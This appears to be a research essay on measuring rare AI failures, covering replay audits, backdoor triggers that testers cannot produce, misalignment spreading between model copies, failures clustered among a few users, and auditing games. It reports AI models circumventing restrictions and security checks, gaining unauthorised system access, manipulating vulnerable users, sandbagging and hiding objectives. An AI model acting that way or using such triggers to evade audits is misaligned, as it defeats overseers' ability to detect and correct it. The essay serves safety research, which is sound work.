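The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed GPT-5 conversations would have detected it before release. The old replies didn't contain it, so replaying old traffic can reveal behaviour new to the candidate model. However, the test was retrospective and the case was easy, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the forecasts.

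An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had calculated in advance how frequent a new kind would have to be for such a result to rule it out. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds. For 95% confidence across all ten, each must have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires about 20 expected appearances in the sample of 700,000, a rate of about 1 in 35,000. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would occur almost 2,900 times a day.

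The assumption that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times is strong. OpenAI tested something similar on its monitor for coding agents by removing a known category's description from the instructions, as if the category were new. The monitor still gave 95% of severity-3 cases a score of at least 2, but fewer than half scored 3 or more. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they might never have seen most of the cases that scored lower. OpenAI says it is developing further checks to show reviewers unusual cases at lower levels.

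OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour in known categories if it occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at that rate, and the failure would occur 500 times a day in a deployment handling 100 million messages a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of including it at least once would require replaying about 30 million conversations, and the grader would still have to recognise it.

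Even in a larger replay, the candidate model would write only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so replay would miss a candidate's tendency to lead users into trouble gradually over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates concerned misbehaviour that graders can find in a single reply.

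Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which misalignment is likely, then correcting for the biased sample. Like other forms of importance sampling, this method requires knowing roughly where the failures are. They add that even this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

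## Which inputs cannot be sampled before a model is released?

Replaying old conversations tests a new model only on the kinds of inputs users have already sent. Some inputs that arrive after release have a deployment-only feature, a property that test inputs cannot have, or cannot convincingly imitate, before release. If a model misbehaves only on inputs with such a feature, neither more tests nor reweighting will reveal the problem.

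Testers may be unable to reproduce a feature of deployment inputs because it doesn't exist yet, is too expensive to imitate, or takes more computing power to produce than anyone has.

### Features that don't exist yet

Users will mention elections, laws and products that came after the model's training cut-off date. Developers will connect the model to tools that did not exist when it was tested. People will also publish text about the model, including its outputs, and the model may then read that text through web search.

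Testers can invent a headline or a tool. That works if the model reacts to anything that looks recent, but not if it reacts to a specific event that nobody predicted.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version of this in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They found that classifiers reading a model's activations could distinguish past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. They then trained models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in this case news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. Further fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers effectively removed these backdoors but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller for the larger model they tested. They took the results as initial evidence that standard safety training is enough to remove such backdoors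 from models of the modest size they tested.

The experiment shows that a model can roughly distinguish news it was trained on from news it wasn't, and that training can attach a behaviour to that distinction. It doesn't show that ordinary training would do this without anyone intending it. The removal result is also less reassuring for unplanned behaviours, because Price and colleagues knew the trigger and could check whether the backdoor was gone.

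They were also able to run the test because the headlines already existed. A developer usually has some real news from the months between the training cut-off and the release, so testing might reveal a tendency triggered by any unfamiliar news, but it would not reveal one that appears only when the model is two years out of date.

Dubiński and colleagues, who also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat data and code with security flaws, provide better evidence on unplanned triggers. When the flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, it did so 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, they first trained models on the flawed code, then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. Code-related cues could still trigger misaligned answers, so in this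 case the safety training did not remove the conditional behaviour.

The Python format was an unplanned trigger in these experiments, but testers can try it before release. Price and colleagues used future events as a trigger, but they deliberately trained the model to respond to them. Neither study shows an unplanned disposition with a trigger that testers couldn't have produced.

### Features that are expensive to imitate

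Some real inputs build up over a long time. For example, an agent might work on the same project for months, reading notes from earlier sessions. If one such task takes 20 hours, testing 300,000 takes 6 million hours, or about 685 years of running time. A developer can run many tasks in parallel but still has to pay for the computing power and grade the results. Testing 300 tasks is much more affordable, but if none fail, the developer can only bound the failure rate at about 1%.

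Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the company's own auditing methods. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to start putting bugs into code only after it had worked across several contexts with the same external memory file. The audit missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work detected it. Anthropic counts its three earlier auditing exercises as successes.

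Anthropic points out that its current internal use wouldn't trigger this behaviour either, though a new tool or new software for running the model as an agent could change that. Because the disposition was planted, the exercise gives no evidence of how often training produces one like it, but it does show that an audit can miss harmful behaviour that depends on a plausible work history.

Real authority is also difficult to imitate. Testers can tell a model that it controls a company's servers, but a capable model can inspect the servers and find almost nothing on them. A more convincing test needs realistic files, colleagues and consequences. Giving the model actual control would make the test realistic, but a failure could then do real damage.

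When many copies of a model interact, each copy's outputs become inputs to others, so the distribution of inputs depends partly on the model's behavior. Testing one copy at a time misses these inputs, and a test with ten copies may not resemble a deployment with thousands.

### Features that nobody can produce

The clearest example comes from AI alignment researchers' online discussions of worst-case training. Paul Christiano proposed training an adversary to search for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, then penalising the model for what the adversary finds. If the adversary could find every bad input, the model would learn to behave acceptably on all of them. He also gave an example in which this method fails.

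Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published these factors. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but testers can't find the pair, so even a tester who understood the model perfectly couldn't write an input that makes it misbehave. Someone may still factor the number years later and publish the answer, which could then appear in the deployed model's input.

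Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A digital signature is one such condition, because anyone with the public key can check it but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. An attacker could build a backdoor that activates only on a valid signature, so that nobody else could trigger it, even by accident.

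Hubinger also considers conditions that may be impossible to satisfy, such as receiving a text that the cryptographic function SHA-512 turns into a string of zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it. The adversary can prove, however, that an input containing the factors of RSA-2048 exists.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a disposition like this by accident, because no training input would satisfy the condition and training would have nothing to reinforce. It would more likely come from an attacker, or from a model that already wanted to avoid detection and chose the condition for that purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests that such a model might choose a puzzle it expects someone to solve, or rely on its own prediction of the future.

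Christiano's proposed remedy was to let the adversary describe a bad input without producing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would count, but "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" would not, because no model could avoid having bad behaviour on inputs defined that way. Hubinger's version estimates the risk from a description as

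(the probability that a deployment input fits the description) × (the probability that the model misbehaves on an input that fits it)

This is the same product as for feature F, but someone has to estimate both factors without examples. Estimating the first requires a good forecast of deployment, and estimating the second requires predicting what the model would do on an input that nobody can show it. The Alignment Research Center adds that if a model knows it will meet a future opportunity to cause harm, the estimate has to account for that knowledge too.

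### The model's own judgement that a situation is real

A deployment-only feature can be a model's judgement about whether its situation is real, rather than a particular word, date or number. The model can base this judgement on many weak signs, such as untidy files or a working payment system. If its behaviour depends on the judgement, the judgement plays the same role as feature F. Testers can reproduce the feature only by making a test that the model mistakes for real use. Replayed conversations seem to do this fairly well, but only for kinds of use that already exist.

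A model can behave well in tests and badly after release without planning to deceive anyone, although the usual worry is a model that has harmful aims from the start, recognises its tests and waits. If training rewards a model for asking permission in simple exercises but sometimes rewards it for cutting corners in long, realistic tasks, the model could learn both habits and show one or the other depending on how realistic the situation is. Dubiński and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that later safety training can reduce the general ones without fully erasing the others.

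Hubinger also describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so with more time to think or more information about its situation. Such a model would have no hidden aim to discover before release. Anthropic makes the related point that a model misaligned only in narrow contexts might do very well in an alignment assessment, because it really is aligned on the vast majority of inputs, including adversarial ones.

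Testers have a better chance of catching a model that misbehaves when it judges an input to be real than one that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, because only the first can make a mistake. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a very perceptive deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. If this happened in one test in a million, 300,000 tests would have about a 26% chance of including at least one such mistake.

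Some evidence suggests that a model's beliefs about being tested affect its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being in a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this technique would reliably reveal misalignment that depends on how realistic a situation seems to the model.

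### Misalignment that spreads between copies

The inputs described so far each set off misbehaviour separately. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argued that a rare disposition could also become common after release. Redwood Research studies how to limit the harm from misaligned AI.

The argument starts with a model whose motives are largely benign and which therefore passes its tests honestly. After release, an unusual input, perhaps a very ambitious real-world task, leads one copy to adopt a harmful long-term goal. This copy has a reason to spread the goal, because other copies that shared it would also work towards it. Current models see only their present input, but one copy can influence what others see because they read the same code, notes and websites. A sufficiently capable copy might also tamper with other copies'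 instructions or with the servers that run them. The goal could also spread unintentionally, since models tend to continue patterns in their context.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for failure rates. Suppose each affected conversation leads on average to R others. One starting case then produces a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

affected conversations, as long as R is below 1. If R is 0.5, spread doubles the failure rate, and if R is 0.9, it multiplies the rate by ten. If R is above 1, the number keeps growing until something stops it. With R at 1.2, one starting case leads to about 9,100 new ones in the fiftieth round. Tests on isolated copies estimate how often the starting cases occur but give no information about R.

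Redwood Research considers this scenario the most plausible near-term way for misalignment to become consistent and adversarial. The misaligned behaviour might never come up before release, whereas a model that was deceptive from the start would have to hide its deception from its developers throughout training and testing.

Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. It describes this as a character trait that spread during deployment through text on the internet. The episode suggests that a model's public behaviour can shift quickly after release. It is weaker evidence that a harmful long-term goal could spread the same way, because the persona was conspicuous, while a copy with such a goal would have reason to hide it. A bad instruction sent to every copy at once could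 also have a similar effect without anything spreading between copies.

The post describes the scenario as quite unlikely for current models, because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It agrees with Anthropic's similar judgement about Mythos Preview. It calls unintended spread through subtle patterns in text speculative, and says any serious misbehaviour this caused would probably be noticeable in current models.

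But the post doesn't expect these limits to last. Redwood Research finds it somewhat reasonable to think that if earlier deployments showed no spread, the next, slightly more capable model probably won't either, provided that recent deployments resemble the next one. But better planning, hacking and stealth would make spread possible, so the absence of spread in weaker models becomes less informative as these abilities improve. Monitors would catch some early attempts if misaligned copies timed them poorly, but copies without a good opportunity might not try at all.

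According to Anthropic's report, rare misalignment could become coordinated only if the first misaligned copies have significant control over later inputs, or if the same triggers are reliably present in many similar contexts. Restricting what copies can write to shared files and instructions would make the first condition harder to meet, but it would not stop a trigger that many users send independently.

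### Unexpected behaviour in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. OpenAI had allowed only limited internal access to the model, with monitoring. OpenAI's existing evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying.

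In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to publish its results, although its instructions were to share them only inside OpenAI. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI observed that each step in a sequence of actions can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not. OpenAI's safety controls had mostly dealt with single actions.

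OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that tracks whole sessions. It also found its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, which could cause failures specific to long tasks without any hidden motive. After restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over several weeks, but it didn't give the number of sessions, so this doesn't establish a failure rate.

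Length and persistence take a lot of resources to imitate, but OpenAI could include them in tests once it knew they mattered. The same is true of the unusual conditions in a group of incidents Anthropic reported, in which four Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The exercises were pre-release evaluations without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models, so they aren't examples of ordinary use.

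Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the behaviour, including reckless persistence and reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that seemed simulated in some ways and real in others, and that had no intended solution within its scope. The misaligned behaviour was more severe than anything in Anthropic's earlier reports, and the company admits that its audits before release did not predict this.

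The four incidents covered seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe, which makes the rate about 1 in 69 million. But when Anthropic built an exercise that reproduced the conditions, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the transcripts came from several models and the automated search may have missed cases. Still, we would expect a large gap like this from a disposition that only rare inputs trigger.

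The incidents also complicate the idea that models behave worse when they think a situation is real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation at first, but later reran parts of the task with clearer signs that the situation was real. The model still took offensive actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Believing it was in a test may have made harm easier to justify, or the stated belief may have been partly an excuse. Either way, a test that convinced the model it was in real use could have missed the behaviour.

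### Do models generalise well enough?

One reply is that most new inputs resemble old ones, and that modern models are useful because they handle unfamiliar inputs sensibly. A model that has learned not to deceive people in a million different conversations will probably not start deceiving them when someone connects a new calendar tool.

The evidence supports this for common failures. In Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, changes in traffic between releases caused only modest errors. OpenAI found that improvements on evaluations based on real incidents carried over to safer behaviour in use. In Anthropic's reconstructed exercise, two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs instead of 80%. Anthropic also maintains that its incidents were severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment, so earlier tests had given some indication of what might go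 wrong.

But generalisation can spread bad behaviour too, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Hubinger warns that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations without the aims its developers intended. OpenAI's model loosely fits this description because it stayed capable through long tasks but became worse at remembering its instructions.

Similarity between inputs is also hard to judge. A request to format an answer as a Python string looks like a minor change to a person, but it raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers more than fiftyfold. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 because future inputs will resemble the tests needs to be confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 will differ in a way that changes the model's behavior, unless there is another reason to think the model behaves well on those that differ.

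## When does a low average hide failures among a few users?

The unusual inputs that make a model fail may come mostly from a few users. Suppose the model fails on 2% of messages from 0.5% of users and never fails for anyone else. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the overall failure rate is 0.005 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. But an affected user who sends 50 messages has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one failure.

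### Rates per message, conversation and user

Compare this with a model that fails on 1 message in 10,000 whoever sends it. The table gives the chance of at least one failure:

| Unit | Only 0.5% of users meet failures | All users face the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversation of 10 messages | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| User who sends 50 messages | 1 in 310 | 1 in 200 |
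| User who sends 500 messages | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

A smaller share of users encounter failures with the first model, so counting affected users instead of failed messages doesn't by itself reveal the problem. The models differ in how often failures happen to the same person. Over 500 messages, an affected user of the first model encounters ten failures on average, while only about 1 in 40 affected users of the second model encounter more than one.

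Ten arithmetic errors for one person may be no worse than one each for ten people, but confirming one person's delusion ten times could be much worse than confirming ten people's delusions once each.

### Clustering and effective sample size

Messages from one user are not independent. They tend to share a topic and a style, the product may add the same saved instructions to all of them, and earlier messages in a conversation become context for later ones. So if one message makes the model fail, the user's next message is more likely to as well.

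Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if two messages from the same user are no more alike in outcome than two from different users, and 1 if all of a user's messages have the same outcome. When a sample contains m messages from each user, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the example, ρ is about 0.02. If a developer tests 30,000 messages, 50 from each of 600 users, the design effect is about 2, and the sample is equivalent to about 15,000 independent messages. With 500 messages from each of 60 users, the design effect is about 11, and the sample is equivalent to about 2,700. This second sample also has a 74% chance of including no affected user. If all 30,000 messages came from different users, the chance of seeing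 no failure would be 5%.

The same correction applies to tests that share a source, such as one of the prompt templates Kaur considered. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated it for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

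Drawing one message per user avoids this loss, but it can't show whether failures recur for the same users. To find out, a developer could grade 50 messages from each of 10,000 users. Both models in the table would produce about 50 failures. With the first model, about 13 users would have two or more failures, while with the second, probably no user would. This check works even if nobody knows what the affected users have in common, although a grader that repeatedly mistakes one novelist's dialogue for failures would also produce repeats.

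### Training on user feedback

Training can create this pattern unintentionally. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

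In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or violence. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Another model wrote the users' backgrounds and included hints that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

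Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest appropriately. It also targeted gameable users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible, so it could learn to use other cues. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users against their interests), the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training.

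This is close to an unplanned rare input-conditional disposition, with a type of user as the trigger. The researchers chose the rule behind the ratings, but they didn't train the model directly to target anyone. A group of 2% is also large enough to find by sampling, since 300 random conversations would include about six gameable users. The standard tests missed the behaviour because they included no such users.

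Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved scores on the safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where a chatbot's booking tool failed. The chatbot stopped claiming that its bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking.

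These experiments used no real users, and the authors acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Since then, companies have reported milder versions of the problem in their products. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this may have combined with other changes to make the model sycophantic. As part of its usual checks, OpenAI ran a small trial with real users and judged the results on aggregate measures such as those same ratings. Harm to 0.5% of users would barely change such an average, and might improve it if those users liked the harmful replies.

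*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that after training on messages that users had marked with a heart, a chatbot said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, because affectionate farewells had earned hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Predicted ratings were therefore used only to help rank candidate replies, not as a direct training target. The side effect was general in all these cases, so they support the 2024 study's finding that models exploit flaws in user ratings, but not its finding that a model can single out a small group.

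### Data from real use

OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Sign of distress | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

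In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the first figure into about 560,000 people a week, out of roughly 800 million.

These rates measure distress among users, not failures by the model, but the first row indicates how unevenly such conversations are spread across users. If users with signs of psychosis or mania each send as many messages as other users, about 1 in 7 of their messages shows those signs. Suppose the model replies badly to a tenth of those messages. The failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 over all traffic but 1 in 70 for this group. If each of them sends 50 messages a week, about 290,000 of them receive at least one bad reply that week.

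OpenAI didn't publish the real failure rate for this group. It estimates that updates to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the kind of distress. OpenAI also ran a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, which it chose because they were likely to cause bad replies. In that test, 92% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% before. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the definition of a failure is also uncertain.

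OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. False positives can distort a rate per user more than a rate per message, because a user who sends 50 messages has 50 chances to trigger one. If the system wrongly flagged 1 message in 100,000, those errors would make up only a tenth of the flagged messages in the first row. But if one flagged message were enough to count a user, about 0.05% of users would be counted wrongly, which is most of the 0.07%. The group of users who really show the signs would then be smaller, and the signs would appear in a larger share of their messages.

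Anthropic's figures are per conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations and those with malicious users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

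About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. An average over all traffic therefore depends heavily on how much of that traffic is software development.

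The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation test, so it misses some. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate", and the 0.076% figure includes only severe cases. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

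Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't calculate a rate per user. If every user had ten conversations that week, severe risk in 0.076% of conversations could have affected anywhere from 0.076% of users, if it occurred in all ten of their conversations, to 0.76% of users, if it occurred in only one conversation each.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and used classifiers to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. For most cues, most users triggered the classifier in less than 1% of their conversations, but a small number triggered it in more than half. These cues aren't failures, but failures that occur mainly in emotional conversations would probably be concentrated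 among a few users too.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. The researchers used Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose among 32 candidate replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. This didn't make risky replies much more or less common. So a developer can't rely on user ratings or a general-purpose preference model to reveal this kind of harm.

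### Hidden stratification

Developers already know to look for people in distress, but a data set can also contain unrecognised groups on which a model may perform much worse than average. This is called hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87.

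80% of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, which is the usual treatment. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for those without one, who were untreated and most at risk of dying.

A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that few of the missed cases had drains. This method requires enough mistakes to reveal a pattern and a person who can recognise it. Experts can instead list and label the important groups in advance, but this misses any group they don't think of.

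Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find failing groups automatically. They clustered the test images using the model's internal representation of each image and compared the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. That difference would have given a reviewer a strong hint that the model failed more often on images without drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the groups the researchers already knew about. The researchers also ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer, which would exclude most rare failures.

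*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that a network's internal representation may not contain the difference that defines the failing group, because training encourages the network to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to its task. Something similar could happen with a language model if the clusters group messages by meaning but the failures depend on format.

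Once the groups have labels, a developer can report the failure rate of the worst group instead of the average. This is called worst-group evaluation. A training method called GroupDRO similarly minimises the worst group's error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), also on medical images, points out that such methods assume someone can define the groups, but the groups that matter often don't match the recorded information. These methods also need enough tests in every group, as separate bounds for strata do.

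### Groups missing from the data

Some users never appear in the data. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, and OpenAI's deployment simulation excluded users who had opted out of sharing their data. People with sensitive problems may be especially likely to opt out.

Suppose half of the affected 0.5% of users in the first example opt out, along with 20% of everyone else. The measured failure rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 16,000, which is a fairly small error. If all the affected users opt out, the measured rate is zero, however large the sample.

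Privacy rules sometimes allow a developer to calculate failure rates per user. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers without anyone reading the conversations, and stored only the resulting labels with an internal identifier for each user. A developer could count repeated failures the same way, but would still need permission to process the conversations and link them to a user.

### Groups that look bad by chance

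With enough groups, some will have high measured failure rates by chance. Suppose a model fails on 1 message in 1,000 regardless of who sends it, and a developer tests 1,000 messages from each of 1,000 groups. The average group will have one failure, but about four groups will have five or more. If the developer published the worst group's rate, it would wrongly suggest that the model fails more often for that group.

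To limit false alarms across 1,000 comparisons, a standard correction would require at least eight failures before a group counts as unusual. But a group whose failure rate is five times the average has only a 13% chance of reaching eight, so the correction would miss most such groups.

A better approach is to use the first test only to choose which groups to test again with new data. The developer could test 10,000 new messages from each group that had at least five failures in the first test. A group with five times the average failure rate has a 56% chance of meeting that threshold. In the second test, it would have about 50 failures and an ordinary group about 10, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Small groups are much harder to retest. If a group sends only 1,000 messages a month, the second test takes ten months, and the model will probably have changed by then.

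## What does a search that found nothing show?

Testers can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. They can write prompts meant to provoke it, follow up odd answers, and sometimes examine the model's training data or internal activations. This is called red-teaming, or an alignment audit when the aim is to find unintended tendencies. If the testers find nothing, the developer can make a search-effort claim.

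### What the claim is relative to

A claim about search effort has five parts: who or what searched, what they looked for, what access they had, how much time or computation they used, and why they stopped. "Our red team found no serious problems" leaves out nearly all of this.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Anthropic more fully. The target was a model that sabotages Anthropic's own work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, the same settings Anthropic uses before a release. A human researcher then had two hours to read the agent's reports and as many transcripts as he could, and the search stopped when the time ran out.

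The stopping rule matters because developers often search, fix what they find, and search again. The last search may find nothing only because training has removed the failures that the search prompts could trigger.

A search-effort claim doesn't refer to user traffic, so it remains true when the traffic changes. It applies only to a particular searcher, target, level of access, budget and model version. But the expected number of failures does depend on traffic. A search that finds nothing might leave a 2% chance that a model has some disposition, and the number of failures that disposition would cause still depends on how often its trigger occurs, as with feature F.

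### From a clean search to a probability

Detection power is the probability that a search would find a failure of a given kind if the model had it. Call this d, and let π be the probability that the model has the disposition, as judged before the search. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(disposition, given a clean search) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

With a 10% prior, a clean search leaves a probability of 2.2% if the power is 80%, but 7.2% if the power is 30%. A developer who doesn't know the power can't tell which applies.

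False alarms also affect the result. If the search wrongly flags a harmless model with probability a, the last term becomes (1 − π)(1 − a). Kaur uses this to explain why a high success rate isn't enough to make a red team's clean result informative. If a red team flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a clean result lowers a 10% prior probability of danger to 1.2%. If it flags 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of safe ones, a clean result lowers that probability only to 6.9%. Kaur calculates that one clean result from the first red team is as strong evidence of safety as passing roughly 4,400 fixed prompts, if the dangerous model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one half as often. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a skilled search can be much more efficient than a larger test set.

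### Measuring power with planted dispositions

Nobody can measure detection power on a model whose dispositions are unknown. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a disposition in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to keep this objective secret. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the same task, and another agent that looked for ten different planted behaviours.

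Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger benchmark of 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, each in four ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was correct.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The team worked under time limits meant to imitate those of a real testing exercise.

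The planted behaviour most like a rare tendency that only certain inputs trigger is in Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and behaved normally in nearly all others.

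| Search | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden objective | Conversation, training data, internals | One agent run | Solved 13% of the time |
| Anthropic, hidden objective | Same | Many runs combined | Solved 42% of the time |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | Conversation | Hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation | 25,000 tokens written by the agent | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs |
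| Sheshadri and colleagues | Same, plus the most useful extra tool | Same | Succeeded in 58.0% of runs |
| Taylor and colleagues | Conversation and internals, no retraining | 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Retraining allowed | 80 more person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed prompts, politician unknown | 30 replies per method and model | Found in 0% of replies |
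| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated test scenarios | About 2,100 transcripts and two hours of human review | Classified 5 of 5 correctly |

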